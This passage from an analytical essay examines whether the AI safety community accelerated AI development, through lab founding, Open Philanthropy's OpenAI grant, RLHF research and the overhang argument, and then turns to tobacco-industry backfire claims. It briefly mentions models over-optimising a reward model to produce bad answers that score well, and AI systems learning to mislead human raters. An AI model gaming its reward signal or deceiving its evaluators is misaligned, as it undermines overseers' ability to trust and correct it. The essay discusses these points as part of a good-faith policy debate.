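OpenAI's origins are better documented. Google owned DeepMind, and Altman emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI's launch announcement said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Musk had attended conferences organised by the Future of Life Institute, which published its pause letter eight years later, though Ngo does not know how Musk first became involved.

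In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million. In return its head, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $3.75 million and university groups almost $10 million that year. The OpenAI grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but about 23 per cent of the $133 million that, according to TechCrunch, donors ever gave. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

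Anthropic is the clearest case. Safety researchers left OpenAI to start it and presented it as a more careful alternative, and by Alexander's account rationalists and effective altruists supplied most of an early $580 million investment. (Those financial ties matter again when judging how the community treats criticism.)

| Claim | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding | Recollections of Thiel and Legg, years later | Whether Founders Fund would have invested without him |
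| Fear of AGI led to OpenAI | Altman's email to Musk; the launch announcement | Whether the founders would have started a laboratory for other reasons |
| Yudkowsky was critical to that decision | Altman's recollection in 2023 | What Yudkowsky did or wrote that changed it |
| Open Philanthropy sustained OpenAI | Its own grant record; a press report of total donations | Whether another donor would have replaced the money |
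| Safety advocates founded Anthropic | The founders' public statements | Whether the race would be slower without it |

The evidence supports some parts of the charge better than others. Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year after OpenAI opened, so it can't have started the company, though it may have kept it going. The safety community also didn't act as a single group. Yudkowsky's allies thought that giving AGI to everyone was close to the worst possible plan, but OpenAI adopted it anyway. One reader of Habryka's messages accepted the charge for Anthropic but wanted more evidence about OpenAI, because hosting a conference where founders talk isn't the same as founding their company.

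### Whether the race was coming anyway

The community's most common defence, also made in Altman's email, is that somebody was going to build AGI anyway. Defenders add that nobody knows who all the competitors are, so no group could have prevented a race by holding back. On this view, founding OpenAI had almost no net effect.

Critics answer that even if the race would have happened anyway, founding the laboratories made it start sooner. In an online discussion of Musk's part in founding OpenAI, one participant conceded that other laboratories would probably have appeared eventually, but argued that OpenAI sped up the race. Its founding meant that there were two leading AGI laboratories to coordinate instead of one, and its published findings on how models improve with size showed other companies that there was money to be made. If a race starts in 2020 instead of 2025, alignment researchers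 lose five years, even if the race was inevitable. To illustrate the stakes, Alexander cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate for the arrival of superintelligence moved from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year, although he thought the forecasters had overreacted.

Some defenders think an early start made things safer. If nobody had scaled up language models until later, they argue, chips would have been cheaper and more plentiful, and the first company to try would have made a sudden leap. People in AI call this unused computing power an overhang. An early start, on this view, spreads progress over more years and gives researchers weak systems to study before strong ones arrive. But the boom that followed ChatGPT also paid for better chips and more factories, so it may have sped up growth in the computing power it was supposed to use up. The critic who raised this objection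 admitted that he didn't know how to model it, and nobody in the exchange offered a calculation.

The dispute is hard to settle because the facts people cite often fit both accounts. Alexander notes that within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. If Google and Facebook had been building theirs all along, OpenAI sped up the race by a few months at most. If they began in earnest only after OpenAI showed the method worked, it may have sped up the race by years. The models' release dates are consistent with both possibilities. Internal budgets and staffing plans from before OpenAI's results might show which is right, but companies rarely publish them.

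Believing that a race is inevitable can also help cause one. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope": people consider an outcome so certain that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a significant force pushing the world towards it. His main example is Altman's email. In 2017 journal notes that became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman looked forward to remembering "the days when enemy was just DM", meaning DeepMind. OpenAI's leaders saw themselves in a contest, and by entering it they gave DeepMind a reason to see one too.

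Suppose that Anna and Ben each start a laboratory, and that either laboratory alone would be enough to set off a race. If Anna had stayed out, Ben's laboratory would still have set it off, so her decision has no net effect, and the same is true of his. Both can truthfully say that the race would have happened anyway, yet there would have been no race if neither had acted. Ngo therefore wants people to ask what policy they would recommend to the whole field, instead of what difference one more person makes. He also holds both founders responsible in such a case, which is a moral judgement that calculating net effects can neither confirm nor refute.

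Ngo's reasoning works best if the race depended mainly on people who might have held back. If a third founder, Carl, has never heard of AI safety and would start his laboratory whatever Anna and Ben did, their joint restraint only delays the race until Carl catches up. Ngo's case therefore depends on how far behind Carl was. Facebook and the Chinese laboratories are the obvious candidates for Carl's role, and nobody has shown how quickly they would have moved without OpenAI to follow.

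### Careful people at the front

Many in the community make a bolder claim, that the world is safer because people who worry about AI lead the field. Alexander defended this view in an essay written before ChatGPT, arguing that a campaign to shame AI companies would mainly hurt those capable of shame and let others take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather have OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reach it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably try whatever safety methods researchers had by then, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings of extinction irresponsible.

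The choice leaves out a third possibility, that a careful company speeds everyone up and then loses. An invented example shows why that matters. Without a new laboratory, a careless company reaches superintelligence in 2044, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. A careful laboratory's entry brings the date forward to 2040. If it finishes first, the risk is 20 per cent. If the careless company still wins, the risk is 40 per cent, because researchers have had four years less to prepare. Writing q for the careful laboratory's chance of finishing first:

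risk with the new laboratory = 20q + 40(1 − q) = 40 − 20q per cent

The total risk is below 30 per cent only if q, the new laboratory's chance of winning, is above one half. If that chance is three in four, the laboratory reduces the risk to 25 per cent, but if it is one in four, the laboratory raises the risk to 35 per cent. A laboratory with good intentions and good safety work can therefore still increase the risk if it is unlikely to stay ahead.

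In a later essay, Alexander doubts that safety-minded companies can hold a lead long enough to use it for safety. He guesses that the companies reason that "the good people" have perhaps two years' lead and should save it until just before AI becomes dangerous, when two extra years of safety research would be most useful. He replies that no such lead has lasted. DeepMind thought it had one, but OpenAI caught up, and then others caught up with OpenAI. Competitors have continued to catch up since he wrote. By July 2025 a model from xAI, Musk's newer company, had matched OpenAI's o3 on the capabilities index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and a year later Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier. The plan also requires a company to give up its lead just when it is most valuable.

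In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argues that Open Philanthropy should have foreseen OpenAI's failure to put safety before capabilities. He considers this the default outcome because companies and people seldom turn down huge profits and power. This is a fair warning about a grant that relied on a young company's good intentions. It is less decisive about the years since, because even an ambitious company may be more careful than the one that would have taken its place.

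In the discussion of Ngo's post, a reader who thinks the world is better off with Anthropic argued that it has done more good alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place, and that a company worried about an AI takeover will probably support efforts to pause. Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the frontier supports that prediction. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with believing that its own leadership makes the world safer, but it also means that Anthropic would not pause in a close race, when the danger of cutting corners is greatest.

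Ngo thinks the argument can become circular. A company that believes in its own altruism concludes that the world would suffer if it fell behind, so it won't sacrifice much for a pause, and the benefit that was supposed to justify its existence is postponed again. Scientific breakthroughs in alignment would reassure him more than good motives do. Habryka had made a similar point three years earlier. He could judge the moral character of Anthropic's leaders only marginally better than that of the leaders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud after giving generously to effective altruist causes. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, he wrote, supporting the company amounted to "adding another player to an AI arms race".

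### Alarm, recruits and the road not taken

Explaining that AGI would be enormously powerful will give some listeners the idea of building it. One commenter on Ngo's post used this point to defend the safety community. He argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race, either because they didn't believe the warnings or because they hoped to win and use their influence for safety. If he is right, the community may have made no mistake, since no feasible course would have produced a better ratio of alignment to capabilities.

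Warnings about AI's dangers may attract governments as well as founders. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a reply to Habryka's messages, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists. He reasoned that voters and politicians assign existential risks to the national security establishment, so talk of doom puts AI in its hands. He doubted that the people giving the warnings would like the result. The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 looks like a step toward national security control. But the controls restricted access to AI, and it isn't obvious that officials' involvement speeds up its development.

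Ngo accepts that some outreach was reasonable at the time but criticises what came later. In his view, the community courted prestigious people, first in Silicon Valley and then in academic machine learning, who understood AGI less well than anonymous commenters on the community's own forum. He contrasts this with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which did nothing for the movement's prestige but, in Ngo's opinion, recruited people who could think clearly about alignment. He also criticises Open Philanthropy for giving OpenAI eight times as much as it gave MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted MIRI's kind of research at the time, partly because few AI researchers supported it.

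Wei Dai, an early cryptocurrency pioneer and longtime member of the rationalist forum LessWrong, disputes that MIRI was the safe alternative. He points out that for years it planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He argues that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan by then. Wei Dai cited a version from around 2013, which he could not remember MIRI retracting until much later, and a former employee who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Part of his case is therefore second-hand recollection, and another participant doubted that MIRI was still planning this after OpenAI's founding.

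Ngo's better answer is that MIRI's plan failed without causing harm. The institute began with mathematical work on what it means for a system to have goals, and when that proved too hard, it had not built anything dangerous. The error only wasted money, whereas the same error at OpenAI produced a leading AI company. But avoiding harm does not make AI safe. A mathematician who contributed an early result to this research told Ngo that he finds it extremely interesting but sees little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Ngo works in the field and acknowledges that he could be accused of promoting it, though he dismissed it for his first five years in AI safety.

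The defence that warnings about AGI were bound to attract people to build it therefore covers some acts much better than others. Yudkowsky could hardly have warned people about AGI without interesting some of them in it. But introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor was a choice, if a small one. Open Philanthropy also chose to give OpenAI $30 million, which it could have kept whether or not MIRI deserved it. When a reader asked Ngo where the line should fall, and whether safety advocates should even stop using ChatGPT, another commenter suggested that they follow simple rules, which were to tell the truth, not to speed up capabilities and not to found companies that do. These rules would have forbidden founding Anthropic and probably the OpenAI grant, but not Yudkowsky's warnings.

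### Defending the benefits, and conceding the charge

A few people accept that the community sped up AI and are glad of it. Cowen wrote that he would put "a different valence" on Habryka's history, and he argued that nobody takes a serious interest in AI safety until there is progress to worry about. One of Ngo's commenters wrote that staying away from language models would have been safer, but she wasn't sure it would have been better, because the models are useful, interesting and a rare opportunity for people like her to influence the world. She conceded that these benefits would have to be given up if AI would literally kill everyone.

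She defends accepting more danger for the sake of other benefits, and doesn't deny the backfire. The reply was that an early start changed only when the benefits came. Without it, people would still have had useful language models eventually, and researchers would have had more years for thinking that can't be hurried by adding staff. That reply is persuasive about the distant future, but it leaves out people who are ill or poor now and might die before the benefits arrive. It also assumes that researchers would have used the extra years well without working models to learn from.

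Others concede the charge. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race" and pointed to a Chinese professor who had just urged his government to go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. The commenter prefaced this claim by setting "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside", though most of the dispute is about those. The professor's speech shows that ChatGPT impressed him, but not that he would have kept quiet if a company without any interest in safety had released something similar two years later.

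Accepting the charge also doesn't settle what anyone should do next. Habryka decided to stop indiscriminately helping the community grow. Another of Akash's readers wanted effective altruists to treat OpenAI and DeepMind as existential risks. A safety researcher who resigns from Anthropic doesn't undo its founding. Her departure might slow the company, or it might only leave fewer people there who are inclined to object. She could be right to regret that the company exists and still do more good by staying.

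## The charge that alignment research sped up AI

Whether a safety researcher does more good by staying at an AI company depends partly on what the company does with her research. Ngo discusses this in the second post of *What just happened?*, published in August 2026 and subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization". He uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal. He charges that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work that turned language models into products, and did so in the name of safety. Most of the dispute concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

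### How RLHF makes an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If a user then asks for the capital of France, the model may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because quiz questions usually come in lists. It has almost certainly learned the answer, but its training has only made it good at continuing text.

To get an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF then goes further. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual formula, the scores predict how often a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

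chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives answers A and B the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point more, it is 73 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so a language model that optimises the score too hard will end up producing bad answers that score well.

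RLHF is alignment research in the basic sense that it gets a system to do what people ask, which also makes the system worth paying for. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argues that RLHF doesn't add the kinds of ability that make AI dangerous, and that it speeds up progress only indirectly, by making AI more useful. But useful products bring in money, which pays for larger models. One of Ngo's readers argued that a company can't release a model it can't align, and that without a product it has trouble paying for the next model.

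*Safetywashing* reported that scores on about half the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capability. A company can therefore easily present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, though the correlation doesn't show that working on those benchmarks makes models more capable.

### From OpenAI's experiments to ChatGPT

Around 2018, alignment researchers had several ideas for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. Christiano wanted to combine many systems that each imitate a person. Geoffrey Irving, his colleague at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. RLHF looked like a sensible first step towards all of these. According to Ngo, researchers mostly never took the later steps, and their work on RLHF is hard to tell apart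 from what a far-sighted capabilities team would have done.

The researchers also needed better models to practise on. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, said in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving told Mallaby that when the team struggled to get models to obey instructions, it decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia chips. As Ngo understands it, he also did so to increase OpenAI's lead over China. But Christiano, another alignment researcher, told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2, the previous model.

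By 2021 John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was working on WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo joined OpenAI that year and remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined Schulman. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad argument. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

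Ngo withdrew his accusation that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling-laws paper, in which OpenAI showed how predictably models improve with size. Readers had replied that OpenAI delayed the paper by about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his position as senior author. He still believed the paper did a lot to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about the other motives he attributes to people.

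DeepMind had bet on training agents in virtual worlds and paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. According to Mallaby, Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he told his new colleagues they had to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

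Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describes an attempt to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that there was no such assistant to make safer, so Anthropic had to invent one, and it became the predecessor of the company's product Claude. Anthropic followed this with its own RLHF paper and then with a method that replaces much of the human feedback with AI feedback. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. By Amodei's account, the company had a working chatbot and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If so, that decision delayed the public's first popular chatbot only until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

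This history weakens the defence that someone else would have done the same work. Irving took the work from OpenAI to DeepMind, and people who had done it at OpenAI founded Anthropic, so the rivals each group could cite came from the same small community. But a commenter under Christiano's post points out that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and that OpenAI's first GPT had no connection to alignment. The alignment community could have delayed the chatbot more easily than the language model it was built on.

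### How much RLHF added

Ngo's best evidence that RLHF mattered comes from InstructGPT, a model whose methods OpenAI described in 2022 and later used for ChatGPT. He quotes OpenAI's announcement that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He adds that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning.

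That addition seems to be wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the announcement, labels fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 separately, so "GPT-3" on its own appears to mean the original model. InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The result therefore shows that the two together were worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, but not how much RLHF contributed. The paper's other comparisons, all between models with 175 billion parameters, don't show this either.

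| InstructGPT compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

Putting a few examples in the prompt closed part of the gap without any training. Supervised training on public data did less well, but the paper explains that such data doesn't reflect what customers ask for. Christiano's claim concerns supervised training on good conversations, which none of these rows tests.

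Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, raised another problem with the comparison: OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its raters. The paper reports that raters who had supplied none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, which partly answers her objection. Ngo first said her point didn't change much, but when a reader pressed him, he conceded that it might bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

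OpenAI's later models allow a closer comparison between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head tests that showed "real but modest" differences between them. One commenter found 002 unimpressive in conversation but thought ChatGPT seemed clearly better on the day it came out. The two davinci models may also have differed in their underlying training data, and 002 still relied on human feedback because its training examples were selected using reviewers' ratings.

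Critics also cite Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which soon produced threatening and erratic messages. Ngo says Microsoft didn't use RLHF on Sydney, which would suggest that ChatGPT needed RLHF to be fit for the public. But in the discussion under Christiano's post, that claim rests on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. A commenter who accepted the guess thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

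Another commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. This would reconcile much of the evidence, because rare terrible answers would barely affect average ratings but would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. If so, Christiano may be right about quality and wrong about whether OpenAI could have had the same success without RLHF.

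### Christiano's estimates and Habryka's

Christiano still defended his RLHF research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. When he started, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked, so that people would move on to its deeper flaws, such as systems learning to mislead their human raters. Methods such as debate also need the same machinery. He also thought that researchers would learn more from a real system's failures than from arguing about imaginary ones.

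He estimated how much his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI, and called his numbers wild guesses. He thought the work probably put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He also thought it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

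Habryka, who was about to close the Lightcone offices partly over worries like these, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He estimated total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, but thought it would bring AGI forward by only a week or two. Habryka expected a longer speedup because he thought this money went to companies aiming directly at AGI, and so hastened it three to five times as much as other AI spending.

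| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since supervised training would have done about as well | At least half |

Multiplying Habryka's figures suggests that RLHF sped up AI by at least 4 to 8 weeks. That is a serious loss of time if every week counts, but far less than the years that critics of OpenAI's founding have in mind. Both men were guessing before most of the boom had happened. The estimate in weeks also leaves out another of Habryka's worries, that Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, had joined the race.

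They disagreed most about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free chat page anyone could use, released before the public had noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He was confident that Schulman's team would have adopted RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and ChatGPT's in November 2022, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. This is a fair reply, though two and a half years isn't long enough to show that nobody would have done it.

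Christiano conceded two points to his critics. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need, so he might have done better to wait. He also thought the strongest case against safety-minded researchers concerned their role in training language models, the part of Ngo's history that doesn't depend on RLHF.

### The overhang argument

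Christiano's other defence is that holding RLHF back would have made later progress more abrupt. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested in a rush. This is a version of the overhang argument, which defenders of an early race also use. Its steps are:

1. Safety work is most effective when researchers have AI systems that are close to dangerous, because they can study real failures.
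2. Developers will pass through that stage quickly if they arrive with a lot of unused potential, such as idle chips, unspent money or untried methods.
3. Early progress uses up some of this potential.
4. Early progress doesn't create much new potential, for instance by paying for more chip factories.
5. So speeding up AI now gives researchers more time when they need it most, and this is worth more than the time they lose beforehand.

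An invented example shows how much depends on the fourth step. The world's stock of AI chips is 1 unit at the start of 2020 and doubles every year. Building a system alarming enough to study takes 16 units, and building a dangerous one takes 128. Once developers start to race, they need a year to put all existing chips to use.

| | Alarming systems | Dangerous systems | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
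| Race starts in 2026 | During 2026 | Start of 2027 | Under 1 year |
| Race starts in 2020, chip stock still doubles yearly | Start of 2024 | Start of 2027 | 3 years |
| Race starts in 2020, chip stock quadruples yearly from 2021 | Mid-2022 | Start of 2024 | 1.5 years |

If an early race has no effect on the supply of chips, dangerous systems arrive at the same time as they would after a late start, and researchers get three years to study alarming systems. But if the race sets off a boom in chipmaking, researchers get only 18 months, and dangerous systems arrive three years sooner. Even then, the early race could be better than a late start if researchers could do almost nothing useful without alarming systems to study.

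Evidence that AI products greatly increased the supply of chips would therefore count heavily against the argument. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also remembers Sam Altman telling staff that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. He recalls that he then heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. One commenter replied that chipmakers are already producing as much as current technology allows, so more money won't bring more chips soon. Another argued that the boom would have come whenever the race started, and would have been steeper if it had come later. These replies are reasonable, but nobody in the discussion worked out how many of today's chips exist because of ChatGPT.

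Ngo also objects that people who use the argument always assume something else will limit progress later. Yet safety advocates have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public awareness and even visas for AI researchers. If they speed up every input, nothing remains to slow progress. Defenders could answer by naming the limiting input in advance and saying how fast it would have to grow before they changed their minds.

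A further objection rests on the possibility of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress no longer has to wait for more chips. Many people in the AI safety community, including Christiano, now take this possibility seriously. If they are right, using up spare chips early did much less to prevent a sudden leap, and it brought forward the software that could cause one. Ngo doesn't expect such an explosion himself, but he argues that people who do can't comfortably rely on the overhang argument as well.

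One commenter defended the argument even in this case, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on, and an earlier explosion would have fewer of them. That is true, but according to the reply, the explosion now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment, which would make it about the worst possible time to have used up the slack. The defence therefore works only if an earlier explosion would have a much smaller stock of chips, which a boom in chipmaking makes less likely.

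### Counting the benefits

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team that works on supervising AI on hard tasks, wrote a reply to Ngo. He accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that he ought to change it if their work had made things worse. He also agreed that alignment research had often made AI more commercially valuable. He thought this was almost unavoidable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But showing that the research did net harm also requires counting its benefits, which he thought Ngo had assumed were close to zero.

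Marks listed some benefits. Today's systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, although he admitted that they sometimes cause a moderate amount. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. They also help somewhat with work that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaves. He plans to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, so even small improvements matter. But he sided with Ngo on the overhang argument and called the defences he had seen "bad or half-baked".

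Ngo answered that counting the benefits would require judging counterfactuals that nobody can judge reliably. He agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of this to luck. Luck explains some of Marks's examples better than others. Nobody had to plan for models to reason in readable English, but researchers deliberately trained them to refuse harmful requests.

If, as Ngo answers, nobody can judge what would have happened without RLHF, then he can't show that it did more harm than good. He says he isn't trying to, and is more concerned that researchers rationalised what they wanted to do. A commenter objected that anyone who says a strategy's harms discredit it needs to say how large those harms were. This is a strong objection to the backfire claim, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that alignment researchers sped AI up, which even Christiano accepts.

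Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the research with. One reader suggested that alignment would be further along, at today's level of AI, if everyone worried about safety had refused to work on capabilities. Another replied that this compares the community with an ideal version of itself. Animals might be better off if every effective altruist worked on animal welfare, but that doesn't mean effective altruism has harmed animals. At today's level of AI, alignment research may well be further along than it would have been without a safety community, and it may still be behind where a more restrained community would have taken it.

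Marks said he might be like an engineer who improves the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make the army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to a peace movement whose precise weapons attract hundreds of billions of dollars to the arms industry. Marks also said that he now publishes less of his research, partly because some of it makes models more valuable and colleagues who want to win the commercial race might object. This is good evidence that alignment research still has commercial value inside a leading laboratory. It also weakens the case for the research, because other developers can't use safety methods that Anthropic keeps to itself.

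### Automated research and capability evaluations

Ngo sees the same pattern in current projects. Anthropic and others want AI systems to do alignment research, but a model that is better at alignment research will probably be better at capabilities research too. He also expects methods for supervising AI on tasks without a clear right answer to produce valuable training data for today's models, but not to work well enough to supervise much more capable ones. Marks would reply that the same methods are needed to control the next generation of models. Researchers can test whether the methods work on more capable systems as those systems arrive, so this dispute is easier to settle than the one about ChatGPT.

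A newer version of the charge concerns groups that measure what AI can do. METR tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are, and people worried about safety generally regard it as one of the safer places to work. Marks himself recommends it over a job speeding up an AI developer. But in a separate online exchange, a critic wrote that Barnes was underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration. The critic argued more broadly that people who think independently about advanced AI speed it up by working out what comes next, since others can then follow their roadmap.

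Applied to METR, this argument could mean that a public measure of progress gives developers a target and investors a reason to spend. The other person in the exchange thought the danger had largely passed, because safety researchers had an outsized effect when hardly anyone else took AGI seriously, but one more safety researcher makes little difference now that the whole industry does. The critic answered that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and still don't think hard about what comes after it.

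The critic gave no estimate of METR's effect, and the case against METR is much weaker than the case against RLHF. ChatGPT's developers used RLHF directly, whereas a test result speeds up AI only if someone acts on it. A company might train its next model to do better on METR's tasks, but a government might respond to the same result by restricting the model. Records of how developers chose their training goals and what investors and officials based their decisions on would help show which happens more often.

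## Evidence that opponents of regulation use backfire claims strategically

Christiano and Marks both conceded points that counted against their own work, which is some evidence that they meant what they said. Opponents of AI regulation are more often suspected of predicting harms they don't expect in order to defeat a rule. Ericson, Carli and colleagues, in *AI Policy for Whom?*, describe the phrase "regulation stifles innovation" as targeted framing and trace it to the interests of large corporations. Such interests give people a reason to exaggerate, but they don't show that anyone did. Nearly everyone who speaks about an AI bill, including the people who wrote it, stands to gain or lose from it.

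### Signs of strategic use

Better evidence comes from how people make a claim and what they do when it fails. Sincere speakers can show any of the signs below, so readers have to check the explanation in the right-hand column each time.

| Sign | How a sincere speaker might come to show it |
|---|---|
| The claim changes with the audience | Different listeners care about different true effects |
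| The speaker's claims contradict each other | Colleagues disagree, or the claims concern different measures |
| The claim rests on numbers the speaker paid for | Nobody else has the data or will pay to collect it |
| The speaker repeats the claim after a forecast fails | Legislators changed the measure, or the effect needs more time |

A company contradicts itself when it tells investors that a rule will cost it almost nothing and tells legislators that the same rule will ruin it. But such signs rarely distinguish strategic use from motivated reasoning, since people who badly want to believe a claim will also prefer numbers that support it and forget failed forecasts. Private records are the best way to tell the two apart, because they show what people said when they weren't trying to persuade the public.

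### The tobacco archive

Litigation in the United States has made more than 14 million internal tobacco industry documents public. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on how the industry fought taxes and marketing restrictions. It concluded that companies described a "policy dystopia", a future in which the policy fails and everyone bears its costs.

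Tobacco companies often argued that regulation would backfire. Fourteen of the papers recorded claims that a policy would increase illicit trade, and nine recorded claims that it would damage public health. For example, companies said that plain packets would become "forbidden fruit" for young people, and that plain packaging and smuggling would force them to compete on price, making cigarettes cheaper. Eight papers recorded claims that a policy would have no effect, and four of these also recorded claims that a policy would damage health. Hirschman thought these two arguments fit badly together, though the companies may have been talking about different policies.

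The documents also show companies planning who should make the argument. In 1989 Philip Morris wrote that it would sometimes need to speak as "independent scientists, scientific groups and businessmen", and finally "as the smoker". British American Tobacco conceded in a document about trade law that its arguments were "sometimes not conclusive in themselves" but recommended using them to lobby governments anyway, which is very close to the definition of strategic use.

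The clearest case is cigarette smuggling in Canada. R.J. Reynolds set up both a group that campaigned against smuggling and a company, Northern Brands International, that maintained its smuggling networks there. Smuggling was a real problem, but R.J. Reynolds was helping to cause it, and the industry then used the problem to get a tax rise reversed.

Ulucanlar and colleagues started from a critical stance, rejecting the assumption that companies lobby honestly. Many of their sources are old, and most concern rich countries. More importantly, their model sorts arguments by type but does not test whether they are true. Researchers have since applied it to New Zealand's repeal of anti-smoking laws, in *Looking back and planning ahead*, and to Scottish restrictions on food promotions, in *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions*. AI companies' arguments would also fit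 the model easily, since almost anyone who opposes a rule says it will cost more and achieve less than its supporters expect. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the speaker disbelieves the argument.

### Commissioned numbers

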